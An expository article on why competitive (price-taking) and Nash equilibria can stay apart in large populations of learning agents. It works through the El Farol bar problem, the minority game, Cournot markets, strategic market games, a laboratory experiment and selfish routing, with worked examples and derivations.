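# Competitive Equilibrium and Nash Equilibrium Among Many Learning Agents: Why the Difference Can Persist in Large Populations

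## Agents that ignore their own impact and agents that count it

A competitive equilibrium and a Nash equilibrium are two kinds of stable state that self-interested agents (people, firms or computer programs) can reach when they share something scarce, such as road space, computing capacity or the shares of a company. In a competitive equilibrium, each agent makes its best choice while taking the current price or level of crowding as given. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent accounts for how its own choice would change that price or level of crowding. Economists usually expect this difference to stop mattering in large groups, since one driver among a million hardly slows the traffic. From the late 1990s, physicists studying large groups of learning agents found models in which it still matters no matter how large the group becomes.

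### The El Farol bar

These models go back to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights. People enjoyed it only if the bar was not too full. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1994) turned this into a forecasting problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*. He imagined 100 people who each decide every week, without talking to each other, whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They know only how many came in past weeks.

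No forecast can be right if everyone shares it, because everyone goes when they all expect a small crowd and stays home when they all expect a large one. Arthur therefore gave each of his simulated customers a few rules of thumb (attendance will be the same as last week, or the average of the last four weeks, or simply 67) and had them act on whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60, while the rules in use kept changing. This average is less impressive than it looks. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, attribute it to the unbiased mix of rules Arthur gave the customers, and according to *Shedding light on El Farol*, even automata with no intelligence can find the comfortable level. Later work paid more attention to the weekly swings around the average, because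 each swing means either a crowded bar or empty seats.

Now suppose that 59 people came last Thursday, and a customer who stayed at home wonders whether she should have gone. If she looks only at the attendance, she concludes that she should have, because 59 is fewer than 60 and the bar was pleasant. If she counts herself, she sees that there would have been 60 people, one too many, and she would have had a bad evening along with everyone else. A **price taker** reasons the first way, treating the price or crowding level as unaffected by its own choice. An **impact-aware** agent reasons the second way, including the effect of its own choice. The physics papers call these agents "naive" and "sophisticated", respectively. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina write in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* (1999) that Arthur's own customers are probably price takers, but that his article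 is not very clear on the point.

In *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, a 2006 review of this family of models, De Martino and Marsili recast the bar as a small market. Sixty units of an asset are on sale, each unit pays its owner one euro at the end of the day, and everyone who "attends" spends one euro on the asset, so the price rises with attendance. If 75 people attend, a unit costs 1.25 euros and the buyers lose money. If 45 attend, it costs 0.75 euros and they gain.

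In 1997, as Arthur recounts in *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the bar problem into the **minority game**, in which agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side gain. Most of the exact results come from that game. Researchers still propose new variants of the bar problem. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026), for example, questions the assumption that the venue is passive.

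### Two equilibria, and an optimum that is neither

Agent i takes action aᵢ, and b is any other action it could take. The sum of all agents' actions, A, is the **aggregate**, which sets the price or crowding level that everyone faces. Agent i's payoff, uᵢ, depends on its own action and on the aggregate.

- **Competitive equilibrium:** uᵢ(aᵢ, A) ≥ uᵢ(b, A) for every agent and every b.
- **Nash equilibrium:** uᵢ(aᵢ, A) ≥ uᵢ(b, A − aᵢ + b) for every agent and every b.
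- **Approximate Nash equilibrium:** uᵢ(aᵢ, A) ≥ uᵢ(b, A − aᵢ + b) − ε, where ε is a stated small amount. Agents might still gain by changing their action, but never by more than ε.

The competitive and Nash conditions differ only in the aggregate on the right-hand side. A price taker holds the aggregate fixed when it considers a new action, while an impact-aware agent replaces its old action in the aggregate with the new one. A competitive equilibrium also requires that the price agents take as given clears the market (demand meets supply) or, where nobody charges a price, that the load agents expect is the load they produce. Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, give the same definitions in terms of costs and averages and call the price-taking case a "Wardrop equilibrium", a term familiar from research on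 road traffic.

An impact-aware agent counts how its choice affects its own payoff but ignores how it affects others. For example, two firms share a server, and each decides how much work to send. More load slows the server, so each unit of work is worth 12 minus the total load.

| What each firm counts | Work per firm | Total load | Gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect of its own on the load (competitive equilibrium) | 6 | 12 | 0 |
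| The effect on its own work (Nash equilibrium) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| The effect on both firms' work (social optimum) | 3 | 6 | 18 |

Price takers keep adding work as long as a unit is worth anything, so the total load climbs to 12, where a unit is worth nothing. An impact-aware firm stops at 4 units because it takes into account that each extra unit slows the rest of its own work, but it ignores the slowdown it causes the other firm. The firms' combined gain is highest when each stops at 3, but they would not stay there by themselves, because a firm that went from 3 to 4 would raise its own gain from 18 to 20 and cut the other's from 18 to 15.

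The competitive equilibrium in this example is far from a Nash equilibrium. With both firms at 6, each gains nothing, but either could gain 9 by alone cutting its work to 3, so the state is an approximate Nash equilibrium only for an ε of 9 or more. With 99 impact-aware firms instead of two, however, the total load at the Nash equilibrium would be 11.88, very near the price takers' 12, which is the usual textbook pattern.

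Price takers do not always do worse. Whether counting one's own impact helps or harms the group depends on the rules of the game. On the shared server, nobody pays for the delay they cause, but a well-designed pricing scheme can charge them for it. In a scheme that Kelly proposed for communication networks, users bid for shares of a link's capacity, and a price then clears the market. According to *A Game Theoretic View of Efficiency Loss in Resource Allocation*, price takers in this scheme reach a fully efficient allocation, but the total benefit can be lower when users anticipate their effect on the price.

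### Learning by keeping score

People rarely work out an equilibrium before going to a bar. The agents in these models learn by trial and error, using a running tally.

Each agent holds a few **strategies**, which are fixed rules that give an action for each situation. A situation can be anything all agents observe before they choose, such as an outside signal or the record of which side won each of the last three rounds, which has eight possible forms. After every round, the agent adds to each strategy's **score** the payoff that strategy would have given, whether or not the agent used it. In the next round, the agent is more likely to play strategies with high scores. The **learning rate**, Γ, determines how much more likely. Marsili and colleagues make the probability of playing a strategy proportional to e raised to the power ΓU, where U is its score. With Γ near zero, the agent chooses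 almost at random. With a very large Γ, it always plays the strategy with the highest score, as Arthur's customers did.

An agent observes the payoff of the strategy it played but must estimate what its other strategies would have earned, and the two kinds of agent do this differently. A price taker assumes that the aggregate would have stayed the same. A fully impact-aware agent removes its actual action from the aggregate, inserts the action that the other strategy would have called for, and calculates the payoff from the corrected total. The **impact weight**, η, is the share of this correction that the learning rule applies, from none at η = 0 to all of it at η = 1.

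De Martino and Marsili point out that an agent who learns only which side won cannot compute the full correction. They describe a simpler substitute, in which the agent leaves the aggregate unchanged and adds a small bonus, proportional to η, to the score of the strategy it has just played. A price taker overrates the options it did not use, like the customer who thinks the bar would still have held 59 people with her in it. The bonus offsets this error, and in the minority game it produces the same long-run collective behaviour as the exact correction.

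Chakraborti and colleagues suggest viewing the state that price-taking learners reach, in the simplest version of the game, as a competitive equilibrium. Learners who fully correct for their own impact reach a Nash equilibrium. Marsili and colleagues attribute the difference to whether learners count their impact, since both groups learn from experience by much the same rule. They therefore reject the idea that only perfectly logical players reach a Nash equilibrium.

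### Waste and unevenness

These models compare the two outcomes using two measures of how well a group shares its resources. Suppose ten users choose between two servers, north and south, in four rounds. A perfect split would put five on each.

| Round | Users on north | Users on south | Imbalance on north | Imbalance on south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | +3 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | −1 | +1 |
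| 3 | 6 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | −3 | +3 |

**Unevenness**, H, is the systematic part of the imbalance. It is the square of each server's average imbalance over the rounds, averaged over the servers. Here each server carried its fair share over the four rounds, so both average imbalances are zero and H = 0. **Waste**, σ², is the average of the squared imbalances over the rounds and servers. For each server the average is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, so σ² = 5. In every round one server was too full and the other had room to spare, but these imbalances cancel in the long-run averages.

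Had seven users gone north and three south in all four rounds, the imbalance would have been +2 and −2 every time, and both H and σ² would equal 4. That group shares its servers less evenly than the one in the table and yet wastes less. It also leaves an opening that the other group does not, since a newcomer who knew only the averages would do well to go south. This is why the physics papers also call H "predictability". In general σ² has two sources, the systematic imbalance H and the fluctuations that agents create by switching about. (De Martino and Marsili at one point define σ² as the fluctuations alone; for the minority game they use the fuller definition given here, and the two agree whenever H is zero.)

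In the minority game, the situations correspond to the servers. H is positive if one side tends to be more crowded in some situation, so that knowing the situation helps to predict the winner. Choosing one side counts as +1 and choosing the other as −1, so A is the difference in size between the two groups. Each agent receives −aᵢA, where aᵢ is its own choice. If eight agents choose +1 and two choose −1, A is 6. The eight lose 6 each and the two gain 6 each, so the group loses 36 in total, which is A². The average of A², σ², is therefore the agents' average total loss per round. If all N agents choose by tossing a coin every time, σ² = N and H = 0. Physicists use σ² = N as a benchmark, and a group with σ² below N is coordinating better than chance.

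### One agent's share of the total

In large minority games, σ² and H differ appreciably depending on whether agents account for their own impact, even though that impact is tiny. With a million players, one player who changes sides moves the aggregate by 2, on a scale from minus a million to plus a million. Marsili and colleagues put each agent's impact at relative order 1/N, which vanishes as N grows. Yet De Martino and Marsili conclude from the models in their review that collective behaviour "depends strongly on whether agents account or not for their impact", a result they find somewhat surprising.

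Large populations can behave quite differently depending on whether the number of resources or situations, P, grows with the number of agents, N. Let α be the ratio P/N. With 1,000 agents and 300 situations, α is 0.3. If the number of agents rises to 10,000 and there are still 300 situations, α falls to 0.03, and it keeps falling towards zero as more agents arrive. This is like more and more people trying to go to the same bar. If the number of situations also rises, to 3,000, α stays at 0.3, which is more like a city adding streets as it adds drivers.

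The physicists mostly let P grow in proportion to N. Their practical reason is that in simulations of the minority game, the waste per agent, σ²/N, depends almost entirely on the ratio of P to N. But this choice also means that agents in larger populations need more time to compare their strategies, because an agent cannot judge a strategy until it has seen how the strategy does in all the situations, which takes a number of rounds proportional to P. In any one round, the agent's own impact shrinks relative to the aggregate as the population grows. But the agent chooses a strategy based on its average over all those rounds, and in that average the swings of the aggregate largely cancel out.

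## Why one agent's impact usually stops mattering in a large population

Long before anyone simulated the El Farol bar, economists had good reason to expect the two equilibria to converge in large populations. The argument starts from a calculation that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Later theorems extend it to whole economies, financial markets and road networks.

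### Cournot's market

N firms sell the same product. Firm i chooses a quantity qᵢ, and the price is p = a − Q, where Q is the total quantity, so each extra unit lowers the price by one euro. Each unit costs c to make, so firm i's profit is qᵢ(a − Q − c).

Price-taking firms expand until the margin on each unit, p − c, is zero, as the price takers on the shared server did in the previous section. The competitive price is therefore c, and total output is a − c.

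An impact-aware firm notices that one more unit earns the margin p − c but also lowers the price of the qᵢ units it sells already, which costs it qᵢ. It stops where the two are equal, at qᵢ = p − c. Every firm faces the same margin, so all of them make the same quantity q, and the margin is a − c − Nq. Setting this equal to q gives q = (a − c)/(N + 1), and the Nash price is

p = c + (a − c)/(N + 1).

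The table takes a − c = 12, so its first row is the shared server again.

| Number of firms | Output per firm | Total output | Nash price minus competitive price | Value of lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 11.88 | 0.12 | 0.007 |

The last column shows the total gain that buyers and sellers lose because some worthwhile sales do not happen. This loss equals half the square of the price gap, so it shrinks much faster than the gap. In a larger market, firms hold back fewer units, and each of those units would have produced a smaller gain.

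By the same arithmetic, a price taker loses little by ignoring its effect on the price when there are many firms. Suppose all N firms are price takers, each making 12/N units and earning no profit. If one firm starts to account for its effect on the price, its best move is to halve its output, which earns it 36/N². This gain is 9 with two firms, as in the server example, 0.30 with 11 firms, and 0.0036 with 100.

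Part of this fall occurs because each firm shrinks as more firms serve the same buyers. If the number of buyers instead grows in proportion to the number of firms, so that the price depends on average output (p = a − Q/N), each firm keeps making about 12 units. The Nash price is the same as before, but a firm's gain from accounting for its own impact on the price is now 36/N, which still goes to zero but more slowly.

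### Whole economies

Cournot's market has one good, and only the sellers can influence its price. An exchange economy has several goods and no firms. Consumers start with stocks of goods and trade them at prices that balance supply and demand, and any consumer might try to shift those prices by overstating or understating what they want.

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, asked how much a consumer could gain by announcing something other than their true price-taking demand. Announcing true demand is generally not the best reply to what everyone else announces, but the gain from deviating goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, provided that the economy grows in one of two ways. It can grow by replication, which means adding exact copies of the existing consumers, or it can approach a limiting economy at which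 equilibrium prices respond continuously to small changes. The continuity condition matters because, where prices jump, a tiny change in one consumer's announced demand could move them a long way.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik modeled more explicitly how prices arise. In their "strategic market games", each good has a trading post where people submit the quantities they want to sell and the amounts they want to spend. The price is the total amount bid divided by the total quantity offered, so bidding more raises the price the bidder pays.

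Most early proofs that Nash equilibria of these games approach competitive ones relied on replication, and on equilibria in which identical traders behave identically. Koutsougeras drops both restrictions in *Price Taking as the Asymptotic Limit of Strategic Behavior*. The paper compares the ratio of market prices with the rate at which each trader could exchange one good for another, after accounting for the trader's own effect on prices. The two are equal for a price taker, and they differ by at most roughly a constant divided by N for every trader in a Nash equilibrium among N traders.

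This requires that tastes and endowments stay within a bounded range and that the amount of each good offered per trader stays above a fixed floor. Without the floor, the amount offered per trader in some markets can shrink toward zero as the economy grows. Koutsougeras shows that the share of traders who depart noticeably from price taking still goes to zero in that case. However, the allocation of goods may approach an equilibrium in which some markets are closed, which is usually not competitive.

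### A market game in the laboratory

In *Competitive behavior in market games*, Duffy, Matros and Temzelides (2011) ran a small version of such a game with 168 students at the University of Pittsburgh. There were two goods, x and y. Half the players began each of the 25 rounds with 10 units of x and 200 of y and earned x²y points from what they held at the end of the round. The other half began with 200 of x and 10 of y and earned xy² points. Each player chose how much of one good to bid for the other, and a computer divided the goods in proportion to the bids. After every round the players learned the total bids, from which they could work out the price.

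Price takers would bid 130 units of their plentiful good in a group of any size. Impact-aware players would bid 95 in a group of four and 125 in a group of 20. There is also a Nash equilibrium in which nobody bids, because a bid is wasted when nobody bids on the other side. In a third treatment, players started with the goods that the group of 20 would hold after trading at the Nash equilibrium with trade. From there, impact-aware players would not trade, while price takers would bid another 5 units.

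| Group size | Starting point | Nash bid | Competitive bid | Average bids of the two types, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Far from equilibrium | 95 | 130 | 94 and 99 |
| 20 | Far from equilibrium | 125 | 130 | 123 and 121 |
| 20 | Nash outcome | 0 | 5 | 9 and 11 |

When players started far from equilibrium, all of them traded in the last five rounds, so they never settled into the equilibrium with closed markets. Players in groups of four bid, on average, like agents who account for their own impact, though session averages ranged from 81 to 111. Bids rose with group size, as the theory predicts. The experiment cannot settle whether players in the larger groups accounted for their impact. The predictions with and without it are only 5 units apart for those groups, and with three sessions per treatment Duffy and colleagues could reject neither.

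The payoffs help explain why. If everyone else in a group of 20 bids 130, a player who bids 125 instead gains about $0.05 on a round worth about $13.70. In a group of four, the best reply is to bid about 102, which gains the player about $1.42.

The third treatment fits the theory less well. In the last rounds, players chose to stay out of the market only about a third of the time, and those who traded overshot even the competitive prediction. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people in a laboratory like to "do something" and that small departures from the equilibrium cost them very little.

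### Private information and shared risk

People with private information can also influence a price because their behaviour reveals what they know. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* uses the term "informational size" for this influence. When only a few producers hold private information, an equilibrium in which prices reveal all of it breaks down, since the producers gain by hiding what they know. Replicating the economy shrinks each producer's informational size, and in a large enough economy honest behaviour becomes compatible with self-interest.

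Gul and Postlewaite (1992), in *Asymptotic Efficiency in Large Exchange Economies with Asymmetric Information*, found conditions under which an economy replicated enough times has an allocation that is nearly efficient and gives nobody a reason to lie. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, studied a market with m buyers and m sellers who each know only their own valuation. Traders misreport their valuations to get a better price, but in any equilibrium the misreporting is of order 1/m and the resulting inefficiency is of order 1/m². With ten times as many traders, misreporting falls about tenfold and inefficiency about a hundredfold, the same pattern as in Cournot's market.

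How fast the gap between Nash and competitive equilibrium closes depends on the market. In *Statistical mechanics of asset markets with private information*, Berg, Marsili and colleagues (2001) say that with N traders it shrinks as 1/√N in Gul and Postlewaite's economy and as 1/N in that of Rustichini and colleagues. A hundredfold increase in traders would therefore shrink it tenfold in the first and a hundredfold in the second. In the simplest case of Berg, Marsili and colleagues' own model, N investors know only an asset's average return. The competitive price equals that average, and the Nash price falls short of it by one part in N.

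Prices can be the same whether or not traders account for their own impact on them. *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing* (Anthropelos, 2012) models n institutions that hold different risky portfolios and trade securities to spread the risk. An institution that accounts for its impact reveals only part of the risk it wants to pass on, because revealing more would worsen its terms. If all the institutions are equally averse to risk, prices equal those of the competitive equilibrium, but the volume of trade is lower by a fraction 1/n, which is a fifth with five institutions and 1% with a hundred.

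When some institutions are more averse to risk than others, prices also change. Those much less averse to risk than their partners can even end up better off than if everyone had been a price taker. All these differences disappear as n goes to infinity.

### Road traffic

For road traffic, the competitive equilibrium is the Wardrop equilibrium, in which every driver takes the fastest route given the traffic. *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (Haurie and Marcotte, 1983) starts from a game with large players, each associated with a pair of places, as if one company ran all the trips between two towns. Under suitable assumptions, the total traffic on each road approaches the Wardrop pattern as the players become small. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026), efficiency guarantees for finite populations also approach those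 for infinitely many tiny drivers.

One player's impact stops mattering only if that player's share of the traffic becomes small. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) studies a similar-looking limit, in which players with sizeable loads send them in smaller and smaller packets. The equilibria then approach the one for perfectly divisible loads, and the paper bounds the distance between them. But each player's share of the traffic stays the same, so their impact does not go away.

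### Little to gain, yet far from equilibrium

A competitive equilibrium can be an approximate Nash equilibrium without being close to any exact one. Paccagnan and colleagues prove the approximate part in a few lines for games in which each agent's cost depends on its own action and the population's average action. Let R be the maximum size of an action, and let L be the most an agent's cost can change per unit change in the average. In a population of N agents, one agent that switches actions moves the average by at most 2R/N. At a competitive equilibrium, it could not gain by switching if the average stayed fixed, so it can gain at most 2RL/N when the average moves. Every competitive equilibrium is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium with ε = 2RL/N, which goes to zero as the population grows.

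This limits how much an agent can gain by changing its action, but not how much the agents would have to change to reach a state where nobody can gain.

Suppose, for example, that a Cournot market has 100 firms and that the number of buyers grows in proportion to the number of firms. At the competitive price, firms make no profit on any unit, so price takers do not care how much they produce, and any division of the 1,200 units among them is a competitive equilibrium. Suppose 50 firms produce 24 units each and the other 50 produce none. An active firm could then gain 1.44 by halving its output. With 10,000 firms, half of them active, the gain would be only 0.0144. Yet in the only exact Nash equilibrium every firm produces just under 12 units, so each firm's output remains about 12 units away from its equilibrium level however large the market is.

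At least the price is nearly right in this example, and Paccagnan and colleagues show that this holds more generally. When an agent's cost is a price times its own action, and the price responds steeply enough to the average action, the average actions in the two equilibria differ by at most √(2RL/(κN)), where κ measures that steepness.

Showing that the individual actions also converge requires a stronger assumption, "strong monotonicity". Roughly, the further agents are from equilibrium, the harder their incentives must pull them back. If κ measures the strength of this pull, the distance between the full lists of actions at the two equilibria is at most L/(κ√N). This bound shrinks to zero only if κ√N grows without limit. It does not in the Cournot example, because the pull on how firms divide the output among themselves weakens in proportion to 1/N. An earlier bound of this type, for congestion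 games, covered only populations that grow by adding identical copies of the same agents.

Sometimes even the total outcome differs by more than a small ε would suggest. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) gives an example with infinitely many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, for whom the Nash and competitive equilibria are the same. The drivers travel ten stretches in a row. Each stretch has a main road, which takes a time equal to the share of drivers using it, and a side road, which always takes 1. At the exact equilibrium, everyone stays on the main road and the whole journey takes 10.

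If the drivers split into ten equal groups and each group takes the side road on a different stretch, every main road carries nine tenths of the drivers. Each journey then takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1, while a driver who kept to the main road all the way would need 9. Nobody can save more than about 1% by switching, but the journey takes 9% less time than at the exact equilibrium.

Cheng and Jiang also prove that if nobody's route is slower than the fastest one by more than a small fraction ε, total travel time can differ from that of the exact equilibrium by a fraction of up to about √(dε), in either direction. Here d is the highest power of traffic in the formulas for travel time. The difference vanishes as ε approaches zero, but making ε a hundred times smaller may make the difference only ten times smaller.

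The same distinction appears in the theory of mean-field games, which models large populations of agents who act over time under uncertainty. Solving such a game for every agent at once is usually infeasible. The theory instead assumes that each agent responds to the behaviour of an infinite population, and requires that these responses together produce that behaviour.

Researchers have proved that this solution is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the game with finitely many similar agents, as Fujii and Takahashi (2020) recount in *Strong Convergence to the Mean-Field Limit of A Finite Agent Equilibrium*. Proofs that the equilibria of the finite game themselves converge to it are much scarcer. Fujii and Takahashi describe their own convergence proof as "a very rare example", apart from some explicitly solvable cases. Their proof concerns an equilibrium in which a securities market clears,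 which is not the same as a Nash equilibrium among traders who account for their effect on the price. Their theorem thus connects small and large competitive markets, but does not address the gap between price takers and traders who account for their impact.

### What the proofs hold fixed

All these results require every agent to become small. A few large traders can keep their influence even among infinitely many small ones. Codognato, Ghosal and Tonin (2014), in *Atomic Cournotian Traders May Be Walrasian*, analyse such a market with two goods and find that a Nash outcome is also competitive only if every large trader demands none of one of the goods, which is possible but a special case.

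The proofs also require smooth responses, which the El Farol problem lacks. The evening goes from good to bad when the 60th person arrives, and no finite L describes that jump. The jump remains when the bar and the population grow. If a million people could go and the limit were 600,000, the 600,000th guest would still spoil the evening for everyone.

Even without jumps, Paccagnan and colleagues have to assume that L stays the same as the population grows. One agent moves the average less in a larger population, but if agents' payoffs became more sensitive to the average at the same pace, L would grow like N and the bound 2RL/N would not shrink.

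Most of the theorems concern firms that compete only once. Firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high by threatening to punish any firm that undercuts the others. Green argues in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* that these threats stop working when there are many firms, because nobody can observe a single firm's actions unless information is extraordinarily precise.

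Aniţa, Behringer and colleagues (2018), in *Cournotian dynamics of spatially distributed renewable resources*, describe David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's later finding that collusion can survive in a growing market if the random noise in the total falls fast enough as the number of agents rises. So even a firm's small effect on the total can matter if there is too little noise to hide it. Aniţa and colleagues extend Cournot's analysis to the harvesting of renewable resources such as fish, and their results suggest that his conclusions may carry over.

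Perhaps the easiest assumption to overlook is that the number of goods stays fixed as the number of traders grows. Cournot's market has one good, and the laboratory game had two. Paccagnan and colleagues let agents choose from a set whose dimension does not depend on the number of agents.

Koutsougeras's proof relies on the assumption in the step showing that at least a fraction 1 − P/(k + 1) of the traders buy or sell no more than k times the largest possible endowment of any good, where P is the number of goods. With ten goods and k = 99, this is at least 90% of the traders, however many there are. With 100 goods and the same k, the bound guarantees nothing. The argument therefore does not cover economies in which P grows along with N.

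A theorem about where two equilibria lie does not show that agents will reach either of them. In *Selfish Behavior and Resource Competition in Multi-Agent Systems*, Courcoubetis and Dimakis (2025) model a large population queuing for shared resources, as ride-hailing drivers or users of charging stations do. They prove that the population settles into equilibrium if agents gradually shift towards choices that have done better than average. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* gives a simple two-route example in which learning can be unstable even though the equilibrium is unique and every driver is infinitely small. Both models assume that each agent has exactly zero impact, so they cannot show what happens over repeated rounds when each learner has a small impact and either accounts for it or ignores it.

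## How a tiny impact adds up when agents learn: the two-option case

A minority game without signals is the simplest model in which learners can either account for their own impact or ignore it. In every round, each agent i of N chooses aᵢ = +1 or −1 and earns −aᵢA, where A is the sum of all the choices. De Martino and Marsili solve this model in their review, as do Marsili and Challet in *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*.

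### The learning rule

Each agent has a preference, yᵢ, which is positive when the agent favours +1 and negative when it favours −1. The agent chooses +1 with probability (1 + tanh yᵢ)/2, where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. An agent with a preference of 0 chooses +1 in half of rounds, one with a preference of 1 chooses it in 88% of rounds, and one with a preference of 3 almost always chooses it. The agent's average action, mᵢ, is tanh yᵢ.

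After each round, the preference changes by

−(Γ/N)(A − ηaᵢ),

where Γ is the learning rate and η the impact weight. This is the scorekeeping described earlier in a shorter form. The preference is Γ times half the difference between the scores of +1 and −1, with payoffs divided by N.

Suppose that 56 of 101 agents choose +1 and 45 choose −1, so A is 11. Price takers (η = 0) all lower their preference for +1 by 11Γ/101, whichever option they chose. Fully impact-aware agents (η = 1) first subtract their own choice from A, so those who chose +1 lower their preference for it by 10Γ/101, and those who chose −1 lower theirs by 12Γ/101.

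### What the learners minimise

Averaged over many rounds, aᵢ becomes mᵢ and A becomes the sum of all the average actions, Σⱼmⱼ. Agent i's preference therefore changes by an average of −(Γ/N)(Σⱼmⱼ − ηmᵢ) per round. Now consider the quantity

H_η = ½(Σⱼmⱼ)² − (η/2)Σⱼmⱼ².

If mᵢ rises slightly while the other agents keep their habits, H_η changes at the rate Σⱼmⱼ − ηmᵢ, which is the expression in the brackets above. Therefore

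average change in yᵢ = −(Γ/N) ∂H_η/∂mᵢ.

(De Martino and Marsili's review misprints the derivative as being with respect to η instead of mᵢ.) Each agent drifts in the direction that lowers H_η, although none of them knows it exists. If they learn slowly, H_η falls until no small change in any agent's habits would lower it further.

For price takers, only the first term remains, which is half the unevenness, H. It reaches its minimum of zero as soon as the agents' leanings cancel out, and nothing then pushes any agent towards a fixed side. Because A is the same for everyone, all preferences move up or down together, so the differences between agents do not change. If all agents start with a preference of zero, they keep choosing between the two options with equal probability indefinitely.

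When η is above zero, the second term lowers H_η as agents lean more strongly to one side. Suppose two agents both mix. If the one with the higher mᵢ raises it slightly and the other lowers its own by the same amount, the sum of the average actions stays the same but the sum of their squares rises, so H_η falls. So no state in which two agents mix can be a minimum. At least N − 1 agents each end up always choosing one side, with half of them on each side.

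If N is odd, one agent is left over. Marsili and Challet find that it keeps tossing a coin if η is below 1. At η = 1 it is indifferent, because whichever side it joins becomes the larger one. In both cases the two sides differ by one agent in every round.

If agents choose independently, the average of A² is (Σⱼmⱼ)² + Σⱼ(1 − mⱼ²), which equals N + 2H₁, where H₁ is H_η with full correction. Fully impact-aware agents therefore minimise waste, the group's total loss, while price takers minimise unevenness.

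The impact-aware agents do this for selfish reasons. Agent i loses 1 + mᵢΣⱼmⱼ per round on average, where the sum excludes agent i. When it changes its behavior in a way that reduces its own average loss, the combined loss of the other agents falls by exactly the same amount. Private and common interests are therefore aligned in this game, unlike in the case of the two firms on the shared server.

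### A small push in a constant direction

The correction has an effect even though it changes A by at most 1, while A is typically about √N, which is 10 for 101 agents and 1,000 for a million. De Martino and Marsili attribute this to the fact that A fluctuates around zero, while the correction always has the same sign, in favour of the side the agent has just chosen.

Consider an agent that stays on +1 for T rounds. With η = 1, its corrections add up to T. If A were a new random number of size √N in every round, its values would add up to only about √(NT), because positive and negative values largely cancel. For 101 agents, both sums are about 100 after 100 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the corrections add up to 10,000, while the values of A add up to only about 1,000.

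The sum of A grows even less than this because learning limits it. When +1 has been crowded for a while, every agent's preference for +1 falls and some agents move back to −1. Nothing limits the corrections in this way. If an impact-aware agent happens to choose +1 slightly more often than −1, its preference for +1 rises slightly and it chooses +1 even more often, until it almost never chooses −1.

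A price taker misses this because, like the El Farol customer, it forgets to count itself. The mistake matters on average, not just in close rounds. If everyone else tosses a coin, an agent earns −1 on average whichever side it joins, because the others cancel out on average and its own choice adds to that side. A price taker calculates that the side it did not choose would have earned it +1 on average.

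### Coin-tossing is a Nash equilibrium too

For 101 agents, a split of 51 to 50 is a Nash equilibrium. The 51 lose 1 each and the 50 gain 1 each, so the total loss, σ², is 1. An agent who leaves the smaller side turns the split into 52 to 49 and loses 3 instead of gaining 1. An agent who leaves the larger side still loses 1, because the move makes the other side the larger one.

If all 101 agents toss coins, σ² is 101. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because an agent whose opponents all toss coins loses 1 on average whatever it does. The gap between a σ² of 101 and a σ² of 1 is therefore partly a difference between two Nash equilibria, which raises the question of which one the agents learn to play.

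Nash equilibrium is little help with that question, because Marsili and Challet describe a series of equilibria between these two. In each, j agents always choose +1, another j always choose −1, and the remaining N − 2j toss coins, so σ² = N − 2j. On average, agents who toss coins lose 1 per round and agents with a fixed side lose nothing. If two coin-tossers settled on opposite sides, both would gain and nobody else would be worse off.

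The agents have no obvious way to arrange this. In *The minority game*, an account of the physicists' work for economists, Kets (2007) notes that players who cannot communicate have no reason to single out any one pure equilibrium (one in which nobody tosses a coin). By her formula, a game with 101 players has about 4 × 10²⁹ of them. Players could work out the coin-tossing equilibrium from the symmetry of the game alone. But anyone who finds a pattern in the others' choices can do better than by tossing a coin, so players have a reason to keep looking for patterns.

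These equilibria do behave differently under the learning rule. Agents who start with identical preferences stay at coin-tossing when η = 0, but with any η above zero, coin-tossing is unstable because even the smallest difference between agents grows.

Other learning rules can lead to different equilibria. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, compared several in the minority game with an odd number of players. Under the replicator dynamic, in which choices that earn more than average spread, at most one player still randomises at the end. In another process, players respond to the others' behaviour with some random error. With three players, the equilibrium in which everyone tosses a coin survives even as the error shrinks to zero, and so do the equilibria in which at most one player randomises. Players in both processes count their own impact, because they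 evaluate each choice against what the others do, so counting it is not always enough to rule out coin-tossing.

Equilibrium selection is only part of the explanation. Price takers reach a Nash equilibrium only in special cases, such as when they all start with a preference of zero. Suppose that 50 of 100 price takers start with a preference of 1 and the other 50 with a preference of −1. Their leanings cancel, so if they learn slowly, their preferences stay close to these starting values. Each chooses its favourite side 88% of the time, and mᵢ is 0.76 or −0.76.

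An agent in this state loses 1 − mᵢ², or 0.42, per round on average. If it always chose its favourite side, it would lose only 1 − |mᵢ|, or 0.24, because the other 99 agents lean slightly the other way. It could therefore gain 0.18 per round by switching, so the state is not a Nash equilibrium. Yet the total waste in this state is 42, compared with 100 in the Nash equilibrium where all 100 agents toss coins, so being closer to a Nash equilibrium does not always reduce waste.

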